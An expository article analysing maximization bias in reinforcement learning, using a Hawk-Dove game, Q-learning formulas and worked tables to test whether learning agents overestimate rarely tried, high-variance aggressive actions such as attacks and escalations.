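# When learning agents overvalue rarely tried, high-variance aggressive actions

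## The claim to be tested and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many such agents keep a running estimate of what each available action is worth and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Because the estimates are based on limited experience, some are too high and others too low, and an agent that picks the highest one will more often pick an overestimate than an underestimate. Decision analysts and economists described this effect before reinforcement learning researchers identified it in their own algorithms.

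A more specific argument applies the effect to aggressive actions, such as attacks, defections (breaking off cooperation for private gain) and escalations, which seek gain at another agent's expense and risk a damaging response. According to this argument, agents try such actions rarely and the payoffs vary widely from one trial to the next, so an agent's estimates for them are its least reliable and should include its largest overestimates. If this is right, an agent can end up more aggressive than its own rewards justify, even though its designers never rewarded aggression as such.

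### A small game with known values

Hawk-Dove is a standard model of conflict in which two players contest a prize and each either attacks or holds back. Let the prize be worth 4 and a fight cost 10. When both players attack, they fight, and each gets half the prize minus half the cost, or (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When only one attacks, the attacker takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing. When both hold back, they share the prize and get 2 each. Suppose the opponent attacks at random half the time.

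| | Opponent attacks | Opponent holds back | True mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Holding back is better than attacking by half a point on average. Attacking also has the higher variance, with a payoff that always lands 3.5 points above or below its mean, compared with 1 point for holding back. Attacking would have the higher average payoff if the opponent attacked less than two times in five. Against this opponent, an agent that knew the payoff table would always hold back, but a learning agent has to find that out by playing.

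### How an agent estimates an action's value

The action value is the average total reward an agent would get by taking an action in a situation and acting well afterwards. In a game that ends after one move, it is the action's mean payoff, which is 0.5 for attacking and 1 for holding back. The agent never observes these values, so it has to estimate them. As Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the obvious estimate of an action's value is the average of the rewards received so far from that action.

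The agent does not need to store every past reward to keep this average up to date. After the nth trial of an action it can compute

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (reward − old estimate).

Suppose the agent's first three attacks bring 4, −3 and 4. Its estimate for attacking is 4 after the first attack, drops to 4 + ½(−3 − 4) = 0.5 after the second, and rises to 0.5 + ⅓(4 − 0.5) ≈ 1.67 after the third. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent now rates attacking well above 1, the true value of holding back. Sutton and Barto generalise the rule by replacing 1/n with any step size and the reward with any target. Most of the learning methods in their book use this general rule, which moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target.

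The agent could always take the action with the highest estimate, which Sutton and Barto call the greedy action. It would then never learn that it had rejected a good action too early. The common remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent picks at random among all its actions with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the greedy one. With two actions and epsilon at 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.

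Sutton and Barto compared the two rules on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each. The purely greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best action had turned out badly and it never went back. This is the hot stove effect, in which learners keep estimates that are too low because they stop trying what first went badly. The claim about aggression is the opposite, that learners' estimates of rarely tried aggressive actions are too high.

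The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value. It is the payoff's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. The standard error of the attack estimate is 3.5/2 = 1.75 after four attacks and 0.35 after a hundred. For holding back, it is 0.5 after four trials and 0.1 after a hundred. After four attacks, the typical error in an agent's attack estimate is therefore more than three times the gap between the two actions' true values.

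The average is still unbiased. Van Hasselt (2010) points out in *Double Q-learning* that the average of independent samples is correct in expectation, so its error is all variance and shrinks as samples accumulate. This holds for each action on its own, when the number of trials does not depend on how earlier trials went. Bias arises when the agent compares several such averages and picks the highest.

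### Why the highest of several fair estimates is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows the mechanism with a small case. Two options have equal worth, and the estimate of each is one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance. If the errors are independent, both estimates are too low only a quarter of the time. The higher estimate is therefore one point too high three quarters of the time and one point too low the rest of the time, or half a point too high on average. If the two errors always go the same way, this excess disappears, because choosing the higher estimate no longer favors overestimates.

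Smith and Winkler's main illustration has three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so each is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This result scales, so with three equally good options and equally noisy estimates of this kind, the highest estimate is too high on average by 85% of the estimates' standard deviation. When the estimates are averages over trials, that standard deviation is the standard error, which grows as payoffs become more variable and shrinks with more trials.

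Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the options being equal. Call the option with the highest estimate the chosen option, and the one with the highest true value the best option. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so the difference between its estimate and its true value averages zero, and the same difference for the chosen option must average zero or more. The proof does not assume normal distributions, equal variances or independent errors, but it also does not show which option will be chosen.

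Maximization bias and overestimation of the chosen action are easy to confuse. Maximization bias is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value. Overestimation of the chosen action is the estimate minus the true value of the action the agent picked, averaged over the cases in which it picked that action for its high estimate. With three equally good options, both are 0.85. When the options differ in true value, overestimation of the chosen action is larger than maximization bias, because the agent sometimes picks an inferior option.

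An error in Smith and Winkler's article illustrates the difference. They also studied three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, again with a standard deviation of 1 in the estimates, and reported an expected disappointment (the average overestimation of the chosen option) of 0.22. Their 2007 correction attributes that figure to a simulation error and replaces it with 0.54. A direct calculation gives a maximization bias of about 0.22 for the same set-up, so the original simulation appears to have compared the winning estimate with the highest true value instead of the chosen option's true value. Expected disappointment is the relevant measure for an analyst who wants to know how badly an agent misjudges the attack it has just launched.

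People do not seem to allow, on their own, for the fact that overestimating an alternative makes them more likely to choose it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the alternatives they chose, as one would expect if they were unaware of this effect. Their overoptimism was greater when the alternatives were close in true value, when those values were more uncertain and when there were more alternatives.

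### Q-learning and the spread of the error

Most tasks last longer than one move, and the agent then has to value an action partly by the situation it leads to. Q-learning is the best-known method for this. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates its estimate Q(s, a) as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

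where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Read aloud: the new estimate is the old estimate plus a fraction, alpha, of the gap between a target and the old estimate. The target is the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor, gamma, that makes later rewards count for less. In one-move Hawk-Dove there is no next situation, and with alpha set to 1/n the rule reduces to the plain average.

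Because the target takes a maximum, the agent treats the highest estimate in s′ as if it were the highest true value in s′, so an inflated estimate there raises the estimated value of every action that leads to s′. In a minimal example from Sutton and Barto, the agent can go right from the starting situation, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, into a situation with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worse on average. Q-learning with epsilon at 0.1 still strongly favoured left at first, because among so many noisy estimates some were bound to be positive. At the settings used, it went left about 5% more often than was optimal even in the long run.

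In Van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the agent could choose among 170 bets, almost all with an expected loss of about 5 cents per dollar, or walk away with no gain or loss. After 100,000 rounds of updates, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a step size of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet at more than 22 dollars. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced this to between 9 and 10 dollars, still far too high for a losing bet. The experiment updated all actions equally often, so rarity played no part in the result. Noise, a large number of options and repeated use of the maximum were enough to cause the overestimation.

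### Why it matters for conflict, and the premises

If agents choose actions by estimated success, an agent's decision to fight is some evidence that it has overrated its chances. Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) derived this for rational agents who start from different beliefs. An agent who tries to pick the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances he overestimated than one whose chances he underestimated. When both sides of a dispute have overestimated their chances, each may expect to gain from a fight that cannot benefit both. Political scientists call this account of war mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) traces it to Geoffrey Blainey and explains that what a state expects to gain by fighting sets the minimum it will accept in negotiation, so two optimistic states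 may find no deal that satisfies both. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) argued that rational opponents could not go to war for this reason, but Slantchev and Tarar replied that the objection depends on letting one side impose peace on an opponent who prefers war. They also observe that the objection is weaker for actors who are not fully rational, since a side convinced of its superiority will not revise that view merely because the other side is willing to fight. A learning agent that only averages its own payoffs is closer to these actors than to fully rational ones.

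The argument about aggressive actions can now be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent's action values are estimates from a finite number of trials, and they contain noise.
2. The highest estimate is too high on average, by an amount that grows with the variance of the payoffs and shrinks with the number of trials.
3. Agents try aggressive actions rarely.
4. Aggressive actions pay off erratically.
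5. Therefore agents overestimate aggressive actions more than any others, and choose them too often.

Each premise needs its own check against the agent and the game at hand. Noise is close to certain wherever an agent learns from sampled rewards that vary. Attacking has the more erratic payoffs in the Hawk-Dove example because of the numbers chosen, and another game could reverse this. Whether an action is rare depends on the agent's history. An epsilon-greedy agent keeps an action rare only while it rates some other action higher, which is in tension with the idea that it overrates the rare one. The step to the conclusion also needs checking, because Ben-Haim's proof applies to the winning estimate, whichever action it belongs to, while the conclusion is about a particular action. The error must also be large enough to change the agent's choice, which in the example means the attack estimate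 must rise at least half a point relative to the estimate for holding back.

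## Calculating how much the chosen action is overestimated

An agent in the Hawk-Dove example goes wrong when it estimates a higher value for attacking, which is truly worth 0.5, than for holding back, which is truly worth 1. The size of the error depends on which cases one averages over, and the argument about aggressive actions conflates three averages. These are the average error of a single action's estimate, whether or not the agent takes that action, the maximization bias, and the overestimation of the chosen action. The game is small enough to calculate all three exactly by listing every case.

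Suppose the agent has held back often enough to know the value of doing so, and has attacked four times, a number it chose before the first attack.

### Four trial attacks

Each attack pays 4 or −3 with equal chance, so four attacks have 16 equally likely sequences of results.

| Attacks that paid 4 | Sequences (of 16) | Estimate for attacking | Error | Action with the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
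| 0 | 1 | −3 | −3.5 | Hold back |
| 1 | 4 | −1.25 | −1.75 | Hold back |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | Hold back |
| 3 | 4 | 2.25 | +1.75 | Attack |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | +3.5 | Attack |

The average estimate for attacking over all 16 sequences is 0.5, its true value, so this one estimate has an average error of zero. That holds only because the agent fixed the number of trials beforehand.

Attacking looks better than holding back in 5 of the 16 sequences. In those five, the estimate averages (4 × 2.25 + 4)/5 = 2.6 against a true value of 0.5, so the agent overestimates the chosen attack by 2.1. In the other eleven, the estimate averages about −0.45, almost a full point too low, but the agent holds back, so the low estimate does no harm on that move.

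The highest estimate is 1 in eleven sequences and averages 2.6 in the other five, so its overall average is 1.5. The highest true value is 1, so the maximization bias is 0.5. For the same four attacks, the average error is 0 for the attack's estimate over all sequences, 0.5 for the highest estimate, and 2.1 for the attack's estimate when the agent chooses to attack. Quoting the maximization bias for an agent that has just attacked therefore understates its misjudgment by a factor of about four.

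Research on business experiments, where a manager tests several versions of a product and adopts the one with the best result, uses closely related definitions. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the maximization bias the "global" winner's curse and the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value the "selective" winner's curse. It adds regret, the true value lost by picking an inferior option, and shows that the selective figure minus the global figure always equals the regret. The selective figure averages over every case, including those in which the agent picks the safe action and makes no error. In the example it is 5/16 × 2.1, or about 0.66. Subtracting the global figure of 0.5 leaves 0.16, which is the average loss, since the agent wrongly attacks in 5 cases of 16 and loses half a point each time.

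When an agent overrates an attack by 2.1 points and launches it, its regret is only the half point between the true values, however inflated the estimate was. The size of the overestimate matters more when something else depends on the estimate. For example, a negotiator that demands as much as it expects to win by fighting would ask for far too much. In longer games, the inflated estimate also enters the Q-learning target, where the relevant figure is the maximization bias. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move that leads into this one-shot game would look 0.45 points better than it is.

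### More trial attacks

With a hundred attacks, there are too many sequences to list, but the average payoff is close enough to normally distributed for a short calculation. Its standard error is 0.35, so the estimate for attacking passes 1 only when it is more than 0.5/0.35 ≈ 1.43 standard errors too high, which happens about 8% of the time. In those cases the estimate averages about 1.16, an overestimation of 0.66. The maximization bias is 0.012.

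The average of a hundred attacks can only change in steps of 0.07, but the normal curve treats it as continuous. Calculating the probability exactly gives 6.7% instead of 8%, with an overestimation of 0.68. The table gives exact results for the example, still assuming that holding back has a known value of 1.

| Trial attacks | How often attacking looks better | Overestimation in those cases | Maximization bias | Average loss from wrong attacks |
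|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 31% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 23% | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 6.7% | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.55 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

As trials accumulate, the maximization bias nearly vanishes because the agent wrongly chooses attack less often. The overestimation of attack when the agent does choose it levels off just above 0.5, because the agent chooses attack only when its estimate exceeds 1, which is more than 0.5 too high.

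The percentages do not fall smoothly when the number of attacks is small. After three attacks, two successes are enough to raise the average to 1.67, so attacking looks better half the time, more often than after two attacks (25%) or four. When an agent has only a few trials, one more can therefore change the result considerably.

How long an agent stays in the upper rows depends on how often it attacks. An epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1 that prefers holding back needs about 80 rounds to attack four times and about 2,000 to attack a hundred times.

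### Formulas for one uncertain and one known action

The same calculation works for any payoffs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the uncertain action's payoff, n the number of trials, and s = σ/√n the standard error. Let d be the true gap, meaning the known value of the safe action minus the true value of the uncertain one, and let z = d/s be that gap counted in standard errors. The agent picks the uncertain action when the error in its estimate exceeds d, or z standard errors. If the errors are roughly normal, then

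chance of picking the uncertain action = Φ(−z),

overestimation when picked = s × φ(z)/Φ(−z),

maximization bias = s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)].

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under the curve above z. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(−z) is the average of a standard normal variable when it exceeds z, which is why it appears in the overestimation.

The formula for the bias follows from the other two. When the agent picks the uncertain action, the highest estimate exceeds the known value by the overestimation minus d, on average. Otherwise the two are equal. The bias is therefore the chance of picking the uncertain action times (overestimation − d). This holds even when the errors are not normal. In the four-trial case, the bias is 5/16 × (2.1 − 0.5) = 0.5, as before.

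*Modelling resource contention in multi-robot task allocation problems with uncertain timing* (2016) gives a more general formula for the expected maximum of two independent normal variables. Setting one of the variances to zero gives the maximization bias above. The general formula also lets us check whether it was reasonable to treat the value of holding back as known. With four attacks and four rounds of holding back, the maximization bias is 0.50, compared with 0.48 when the value of holding back is certain. The agent's uncertainty about holding back hardly matters because its payoffs vary so little.

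The next table gives all three results in standard errors, so it applies to any pair of actions of this kind. A negative gap means the uncertain action is truly better. For negative gaps, the bias formula uses the absolute value of z.

| True gap (z) | Chance of picking the uncertain action | Overestimation when picked | Maximization bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
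| 0.5 | 31% | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 0.0004 |

The standard deviation and the number of trials affect these results only through s, so doubling the standard deviation has the same effect as dividing the number of trials by four. If the agent with a hundred attacks had attacked only 25 times, or if its attack payoffs had a standard deviation of 7 instead of 3.5, attacking would look better in 24% of cases instead of 8%. The overestimation would rise only from 0.66 to 0.91, but the maximization bias would be eight times as large, at about 0.1.

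When the true gap between the actions is larger, the agent wrongly prefers attacking less often, but overestimates it by more when it does. With a gap of 1 point, the hundred-attack agent would wrongly prefer attacking in only about two cases in a thousand, but would overestimate it by 1.1 points on average in those cases. With a gap of a quarter point, it would wrongly attack in 24% of cases, with an average overestimation of 0.46. The agent can therefore greatly overestimate a clearly bad action, but this is rare, and its frequent mistakes involve actions that are nearly as good as the alternative.

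In the row for −1, the uncertain action is the better one and the agent picks it 84% of the time. When it does, its estimate is still 0.29 standard errors too high on average. An agent that is right to attack therefore also overrates its attacks, though by less than one that is wrong to attack, so overestimation alone isn't evidence of a bad decision.

### Known bounds and their assumptions

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly bounded the maximization bias instead of calculating it for particular actions. The oldest of these results comes from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their concern was not too few trials but function approximation, the use of a neural network or similar model to store the estimates, which generalises between situations and so gets many of them slightly wrong. They modelled the errors as independent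 and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, with the same ε for every action. If all m actions in the next situation have the same true value, the Q-learning target is too high on average by

γ × ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1).

On average, m random points cut an interval of width 2ε into m + 1 equal pieces, so the highest point lies 2ε/(m + 1) below the top. Before discounting, the overestimation is a third of ε with two actions and 82% of ε with ten. When the true values differ, the result is an upper bound. The overestimation drops to zero once the gap between the best and second-best action is too wide for their errors to reverse the order.

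Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to be near the upper bound in navigation tasks, where many movements are about equally good, and near zero in game playing, where few moves are good. But a conflict with only two good moves can still produce a sizeable bias if they are nearly equal in value, as attacking and holding back may be.

They also calculated when to expect the bias to stop Q-learning from finding the best policy. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with five actions and errors of up to 0.1 either way, the overestimation per step is about 0.067. If this happens at every step of the best path, they expect learning to fail once the discount factor exceeds about 0.94. In their simulated robot experiments, some learned values were too high by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1.

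Applying this bound to an agent that averages its payoffs requires a value for ε. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) matches variances to set ε equal to √3 times the standard error. For attacks in the example, ε is 3.03 after four trials and 0.61 after a hundred. With two actions and no discounting, the bound is then 1.01 after four trials and 0.20 after a hundred, while the exact bias is 0.5 and 0.012. The bound is twice the exact bias after four trials and about seventeen times the exact bias after a hundred, mainly because it ignores the gap between the actions.

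The 2025 result by Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, is a lower bound. It concerns a move that leads to a situation with k actions whose payoffs are normally distributed with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ. If the agent averages its payoffs and has made N × k trials in that situation, it overestimates the move by at least

γ × σ × √(ln k) / √(π × ln 2 × N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For two actions without discounting this comes to 0.56 standard errors. For three it is 0.71, consistent with the 0.85 that Smith and Winkler found for three equally good options. With the attack's standard deviation of 3.5 and ten equally good actions, the overestimation is at least 0.36 after a hundred trials of each. Getting the lower bound below half a point takes at least 52 trials of each action, or 520 in all. The dependence on k is weak, because going from two actions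 to ten does not even double the bound, while quadrupling N halves it.

Their proof also covers some unequal trial counts. It requires that 1/n + 1/n′ be at least 2/N for every pair of actions, where n and n′ are the numbers of times the agent has tried each. The expected highest estimate is then at least as large as it would be if the agent had tried every action N times. The actions' payoffs must still have equal means and equal standard deviations, which is not true of attacking and holding back.

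In teams of learning agents, the number of options grows exponentially with the number of agents. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperative teams in which a central learner estimates the value of joint actions, each of which specifies one action for every member. A team of N members with A actions each has A^N joint actions. If the errors in the joint estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the maximization bias is at most σ × √(2N × ln A). This bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. With two actions each, it is 1.67σ for two agents and 3.33σ for eight.

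The overestimation grows faster with the number of agents if the errors are assumed to be in each agent's separate value. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates this result for learners that build the joint value from those separate values. If the joint value is their sum, each agent's maximum adds its own bias, so the total grows in proportion to the number of agents. This is compatible with the bound from Li and colleagues, because the summed errors of N agents have a standard deviation √N times that of one agent, and putting that into the bound turns its square root into N.

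Both results concern a learner that maximises over the actions of a whole team, so they don't imply that an agent's own overestimation rises with every opponent it faces. A Hawk-Dove player choosing only between its own two actions takes the higher of two estimates however many opponents there are, although more opponents may make its payoffs more erratic.

### Unequal noise and unequal trials

The argument about aggression depends on the errors being unequal, so a bound that gives every action the same error can't test it. Equal errors are especially doubtful for joint actions. If three agents each attack at random in one round out of twenty, all three attack together about once in 8,000 rounds, so the estimate for a joint attack is based on far fewer trials than the estimate for joint restraint.

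In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) reports a 1985 bound by the statistician Terje Aven that holds for any true values and any variances. For M actions, the maximization bias is at most √[(M − 1)/M × the sum of the squared standard errors]. When the value of holding back is known, this gives 1.24 after four attacks and 0.25 after a hundred. The true biases are 0.5 and 0.012, so the bound is valid here but loose. Van Hasselt also proves that the bias is zero only if every truly best action is certain to have the highest estimate. In the example, any chance that attacking has the higher estimate therefore produces some bias.

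The formula for two uncertain actions can be used to calculate how much unequal trials add to the maximization bias. Suppose two agents have each played 100 rounds of the Hawk-Dove game against the opponent that attacks half the time. One has attacked 50 times and held back 50 times, and the other has attacked 4 times and held back 96 times. Both agents fixed these numbers beforehand. The normal approximation gives a bias of about 0.045 for the even split and 0.48 for the uneven one. Attacking rarely makes the bias about ten times larger, even though both agents have played the same number of rounds.

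With more than two actions, the expected highest estimate is a sum with one term for each action. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives the formula

E[highest estimate] = Σᵢ ∫ x × fᵢ(x) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ Fⱼ(x) dx,

where fᵢ is the probability density of action i's estimate and Fⱼ(x) is the chance that action j's estimate lies below x. The estimates must be independent, but each may have its own mean, standard deviation and number of trials. Each term covers the cases in which one particular action has the highest estimate. Dividing a term by the chance of those cases gives the action's average estimate when it wins, and subtracting its true value gives its overestimation.

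## Finding which action the error is credited to

In a game that ends after one move, the agent uses the highest estimate only to choose its move. In a longer game, Q-learning also uses the highest estimate to update the value of the previous move, and this update leaves the noisy estimates unchanged. If a few lucky trials give a noisy action the highest estimate, the update inflates the value of the previous move. That move may not be aggressive, so showing that the agent overvalues aggressive actions requires checking which action receives the error.

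### A threat before the attack

This version of the Hawk-Dove example adds an earlier move. The agent first chooses between settling, which ends the game with a certain payoff of 1.2, and threatening, which gives no immediate payoff and leads to the choice between attacking and holding back. After a threat, the agent's best action is to hold back, which gives 1. With no discounting, the true value of threatening is therefore 1, which is 0.2 less than settling.

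Suppose again that the agent knows the value of holding back and has tried attacking four times. It then makes one update to the value of threatening, setting it to the higher of its estimates for attacking and holding back. That higher estimate averages 1.5 over the sixteen possible sequences of results.

| Action | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold back | 1 | 1 |
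| Threaten | 1 | 1.5 |
| Settle | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The attack's estimate is right on average because its low results offset its high ones. The threat's estimate is too high on average because it is the maximum of the attack's estimate and the 1 for holding back. When the trial attacks go badly, that maximum is 1, however low the attack's estimate falls, and when they go well, it is the full high estimate.

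The estimate of 1.5 is an average over agents, and no single agent in this game holds it. Eleven agents in sixteen value the threat at 1 and correctly settle. The other five threaten and then attack, because the same lucky trials raised their estimates of both actions. They get 0.5 on average instead of 1.2.

Almost every agent makes this mistake if one threat can lead to many different confrontations. Suppose the agent faces one of a hundred opponents, learns which one only after threatening, and has made four trial attacks against each. Its estimate for threatening is the average, over all hundred opponents, of the higher of its estimates for attacking and holding back. That average will almost always exceed the 1.2 it would get by settling, so it threatens. It then holds back against about 69% of opponents and attacks the other 31%, for an average payoff of 0.84. Of the 0.36 points it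 loses by not settling, 0.2 comes from the threat itself and 0.16 from wrong attacks, so looking for the error only in its attacks would miss more than half of the loss.

These figures come from a simplified calculation in which the agent finishes all its trials and then makes one backward update. Döring and colleagues use the same simplification, as van Hasselt did earlier, because ordinary Q-learning's mix of averages and maxima is hard to calculate. An ordinary Q-learning agent updates its value for threatening throughout, including when its estimate for attacking is based on only one or two trials. If it updated that value after each of the four attacks with a step size of 1/n, it would average four maxima with expected values of 2.5, 1.75, 1.63 and 1.5, and would value threatening at about 1.84. The simplification therefore understates the error here. Döring and colleagues prove that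 this holds generally for equally good options with normally distributed payoffs, provided the agent has explored them all sufficiently.

### The same effect without a conflict

Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, reran Sutton and Barto's example of going left or right, which has the same structure as the threat game but involves no aggressive action. Going left always gives a reward of 0 and leads to a situation, B, where every option has a noisy reward that averages −0.1. Q-learning overrates going left, even though the reward for that action never varies, because all the noisy rewards come one step later.

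An agent that knew the true values would go left in 5% of episodes, only because it sometimes acts at random. Averaged over 10,000 runs, Q-learning went left more often than that at first. The difference shrank over the 300 episodes that Sutton and Barto plotted but did not disappear.

Two details of the set-up help explain why the error lasts. First, all estimates start at 0, which is higher than the true value of any action in B, so the highest estimate there can't fall below 0 until the agent has tried every action, however badly the first few turned out. Second, the agent uses a constant step size of 0.1, so it keeps giving weight to recent rewards and its estimates never settle. For an action with a reward variance of 1, the estimate keeps a standard deviation of √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23, more than twice the gap of 0.1 between left and right. With a step size of 1/n and continued trials of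 every action, the error would eventually fade. Because the gap is small, each wrong turn loses only 0.1 points on average.

### Only a difference between branches changes the choice

Döring and colleagues point out that inflating every action value by the same amount changes neither the agent's preferred action nor its exploration. The trouble comes from local differences in inflation, which they show with a two-sided problem. From the start, the agent can go left, right or down. Going down is worth 0. Left and right each give a reward of 0 and lead to a situation with several noisy options. The options have a positive mean on the left and a negative mean on the right, so left is the best move. If the options on the right are much noisier or more numerous, Q-learning can still prefer right for a long time.

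For example, suppose the left branch has two options, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the right branch has ten, each with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. After 100 visits to each branch, spread evenly over its options, the highest estimate averages 0.58 on the left and 1.20 on the right. Right looks better by more than half a point, although it is actually worse by one point. On average, right keeps looking better until the agent has visited each branch about 264 times.

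In the threat example, only the estimate for threatening is inflated, because settling ends the game and its target therefore includes no maximum over later actions. If settling instead led to another choice that was just as noisy, its estimate would also be inflated by 0.5. The average estimates would then be 1.7 for settling and 1.5 for threatening, and the agent would tend to rank them correctly. This bias in Q-learning therefore favors actions that continue the interaction over those that end it, whether or not they are hostile.

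### What this implies for aggressive moves

A peaceful move is also overrated if it leads to many poorly tested options. Suppose the agent could also open talks, which lead to a choice among five proposals. Each proposal is truly worth 1, has a payoff standard deviation of 1, and has been tried four times. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.5, and the highest of the five estimates is about 1.58 on average. Talks and threats are both truly worth 1, but the agent overrates talks slightly more. Each proposal's payoff varies far less than an attack's, but having more options that are equally good makes up for this.

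Taking the maximum over next-step estimates can inflate the estimated value of an attack that opens a long war with further decisions, because that value includes the highest estimate in the situation that follows. It can't inflate the estimated value of an attack that ends the game, because there is no next step.

Escalation is overvalued most when each step up opens more untested options. Suppose each rung of a ladder offers three choices: hold back for 1, attack with the payoffs of the example, or climb to the next rung. The top rung offers only the first two. The agent has attacked four times on each rung, with independent results across rungs. Holding back is still the best choice on every rung, so the opening threat that leads to the first rung has a true value of 1, however long the ladder.

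| Rungs on the ladder | Average estimate for the opening threat | Chance that it exceeds the settlement's 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.87 | 53% |
| 3 | 2.15 | 68% |
| 4 | 2.37 | 78% |

Each rung adds another attack estimate that may be too high by chance, and the maximum passes the highest one down to the bottom rung. Each new rung adds less to the overestimate, because it matters only when its estimate is higher than all the others.

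The table assumes four attacks on every rung, which would take an agent many games. An epsilon-greedy agent that prefers settling and holding back, with epsilon at 0.1, threatens in 5% of games and attacks after 5% of its threats. It therefore attacks about once in 400 games and needs about 1,600 games for four trials. It would reach higher rungs even more rarely. If the agent had attacked only once on the second rung, a two-rung ladder would inflate the estimated value of the opening threat to 2.75 instead of 1.87. The argument about aggression is stronger for the first steps of an escalation than for the final attack, because a move that the agent rarely makes leads to situations it has rarely seen, where every option has had few trials.

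### How errors build up over several steps

On the ladder, the agent can use only one of the inflated attack estimates, since an attack ends the game. Errors add up in full when the agent must make several noisy choices in a row. Suppose a threat commits the agent to three rounds of Hawk-Dove, each with its own four trial attacks, and the agent updates backward from the last round. Each round adds a bias of 0.5, so the agent values the threat at 4.5 on average, although it is worth 3. With a discount factor below 1, later rounds would add less bias.

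Zhu and Rigotti tested a task of this kind. The agent crosses a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner, where its final move gives a reward of 5. Every earlier move gives a random reward with a mean of −1. This reward ranges from −2 to 0 in the low-variance version of the task, −6 to 4 in the medium-variance version, and −12 to 10 in the high-variance version. The standard deviations are about 0.6, 2.9 and 6.4, but the true values are the same in all three versions. After 10,000 episodes, Q-learning still overestimated the best opening move. It also received less reward per step than the two corrected algorithms in the medium and high-variance versions, but the differences were small in the low-variance version.

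An underestimate does not travel backward as easily as an overestimate. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, analyzes the two separately. The starting point is a formula for the error in the highest estimate of a situation:

error in the highest estimate = maximum over actions of (error in the action's estimate − the action's true gap to the best action).

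In the Hawk-Dove game, attacking has a true gap of 0.5, meaning it is worth 0.5 less than holding back. If the estimate for attacking is 1.75 too high, an error of 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 passes back to the threat. If it is 1.75 too low, no error passes back, because the maximum is then the estimate for holding back, which is correct. An inferior action can therefore spread an overestimate but never an underestimate. An underestimate of the best action does spread, though another action with a higher estimate can reduce or cancel it.

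Lee uses this asymmetry to derive separate guarantees of how fast underestimates and overestimates shrink when the step size is constant. The guarantee for underestimates depends only on how the best actions behave. The guarantee for overestimates must cover every action the agent might come to prefer, so the rate it guarantees is never faster and can be much slower.

Lee's worked example has one situation and two actions. Both actions always pay 0 and return the agent to the same situation, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.05, and the learner updates the common action on 90% of steps and the rare action on 10%. The common action's estimate starts 20 points too low and the rare one's starts 1 point too high. In a version without randomness, where every step applies the average update, the common action's underestimate is gone after about 70 steps. By then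 the rare action's overestimate has fallen only to about 0.97, and it takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Meanwhile the rare action's error spreads to the common action, whose estimate rises above its true value and then stays about 91% as large as the rare one's as both fall.

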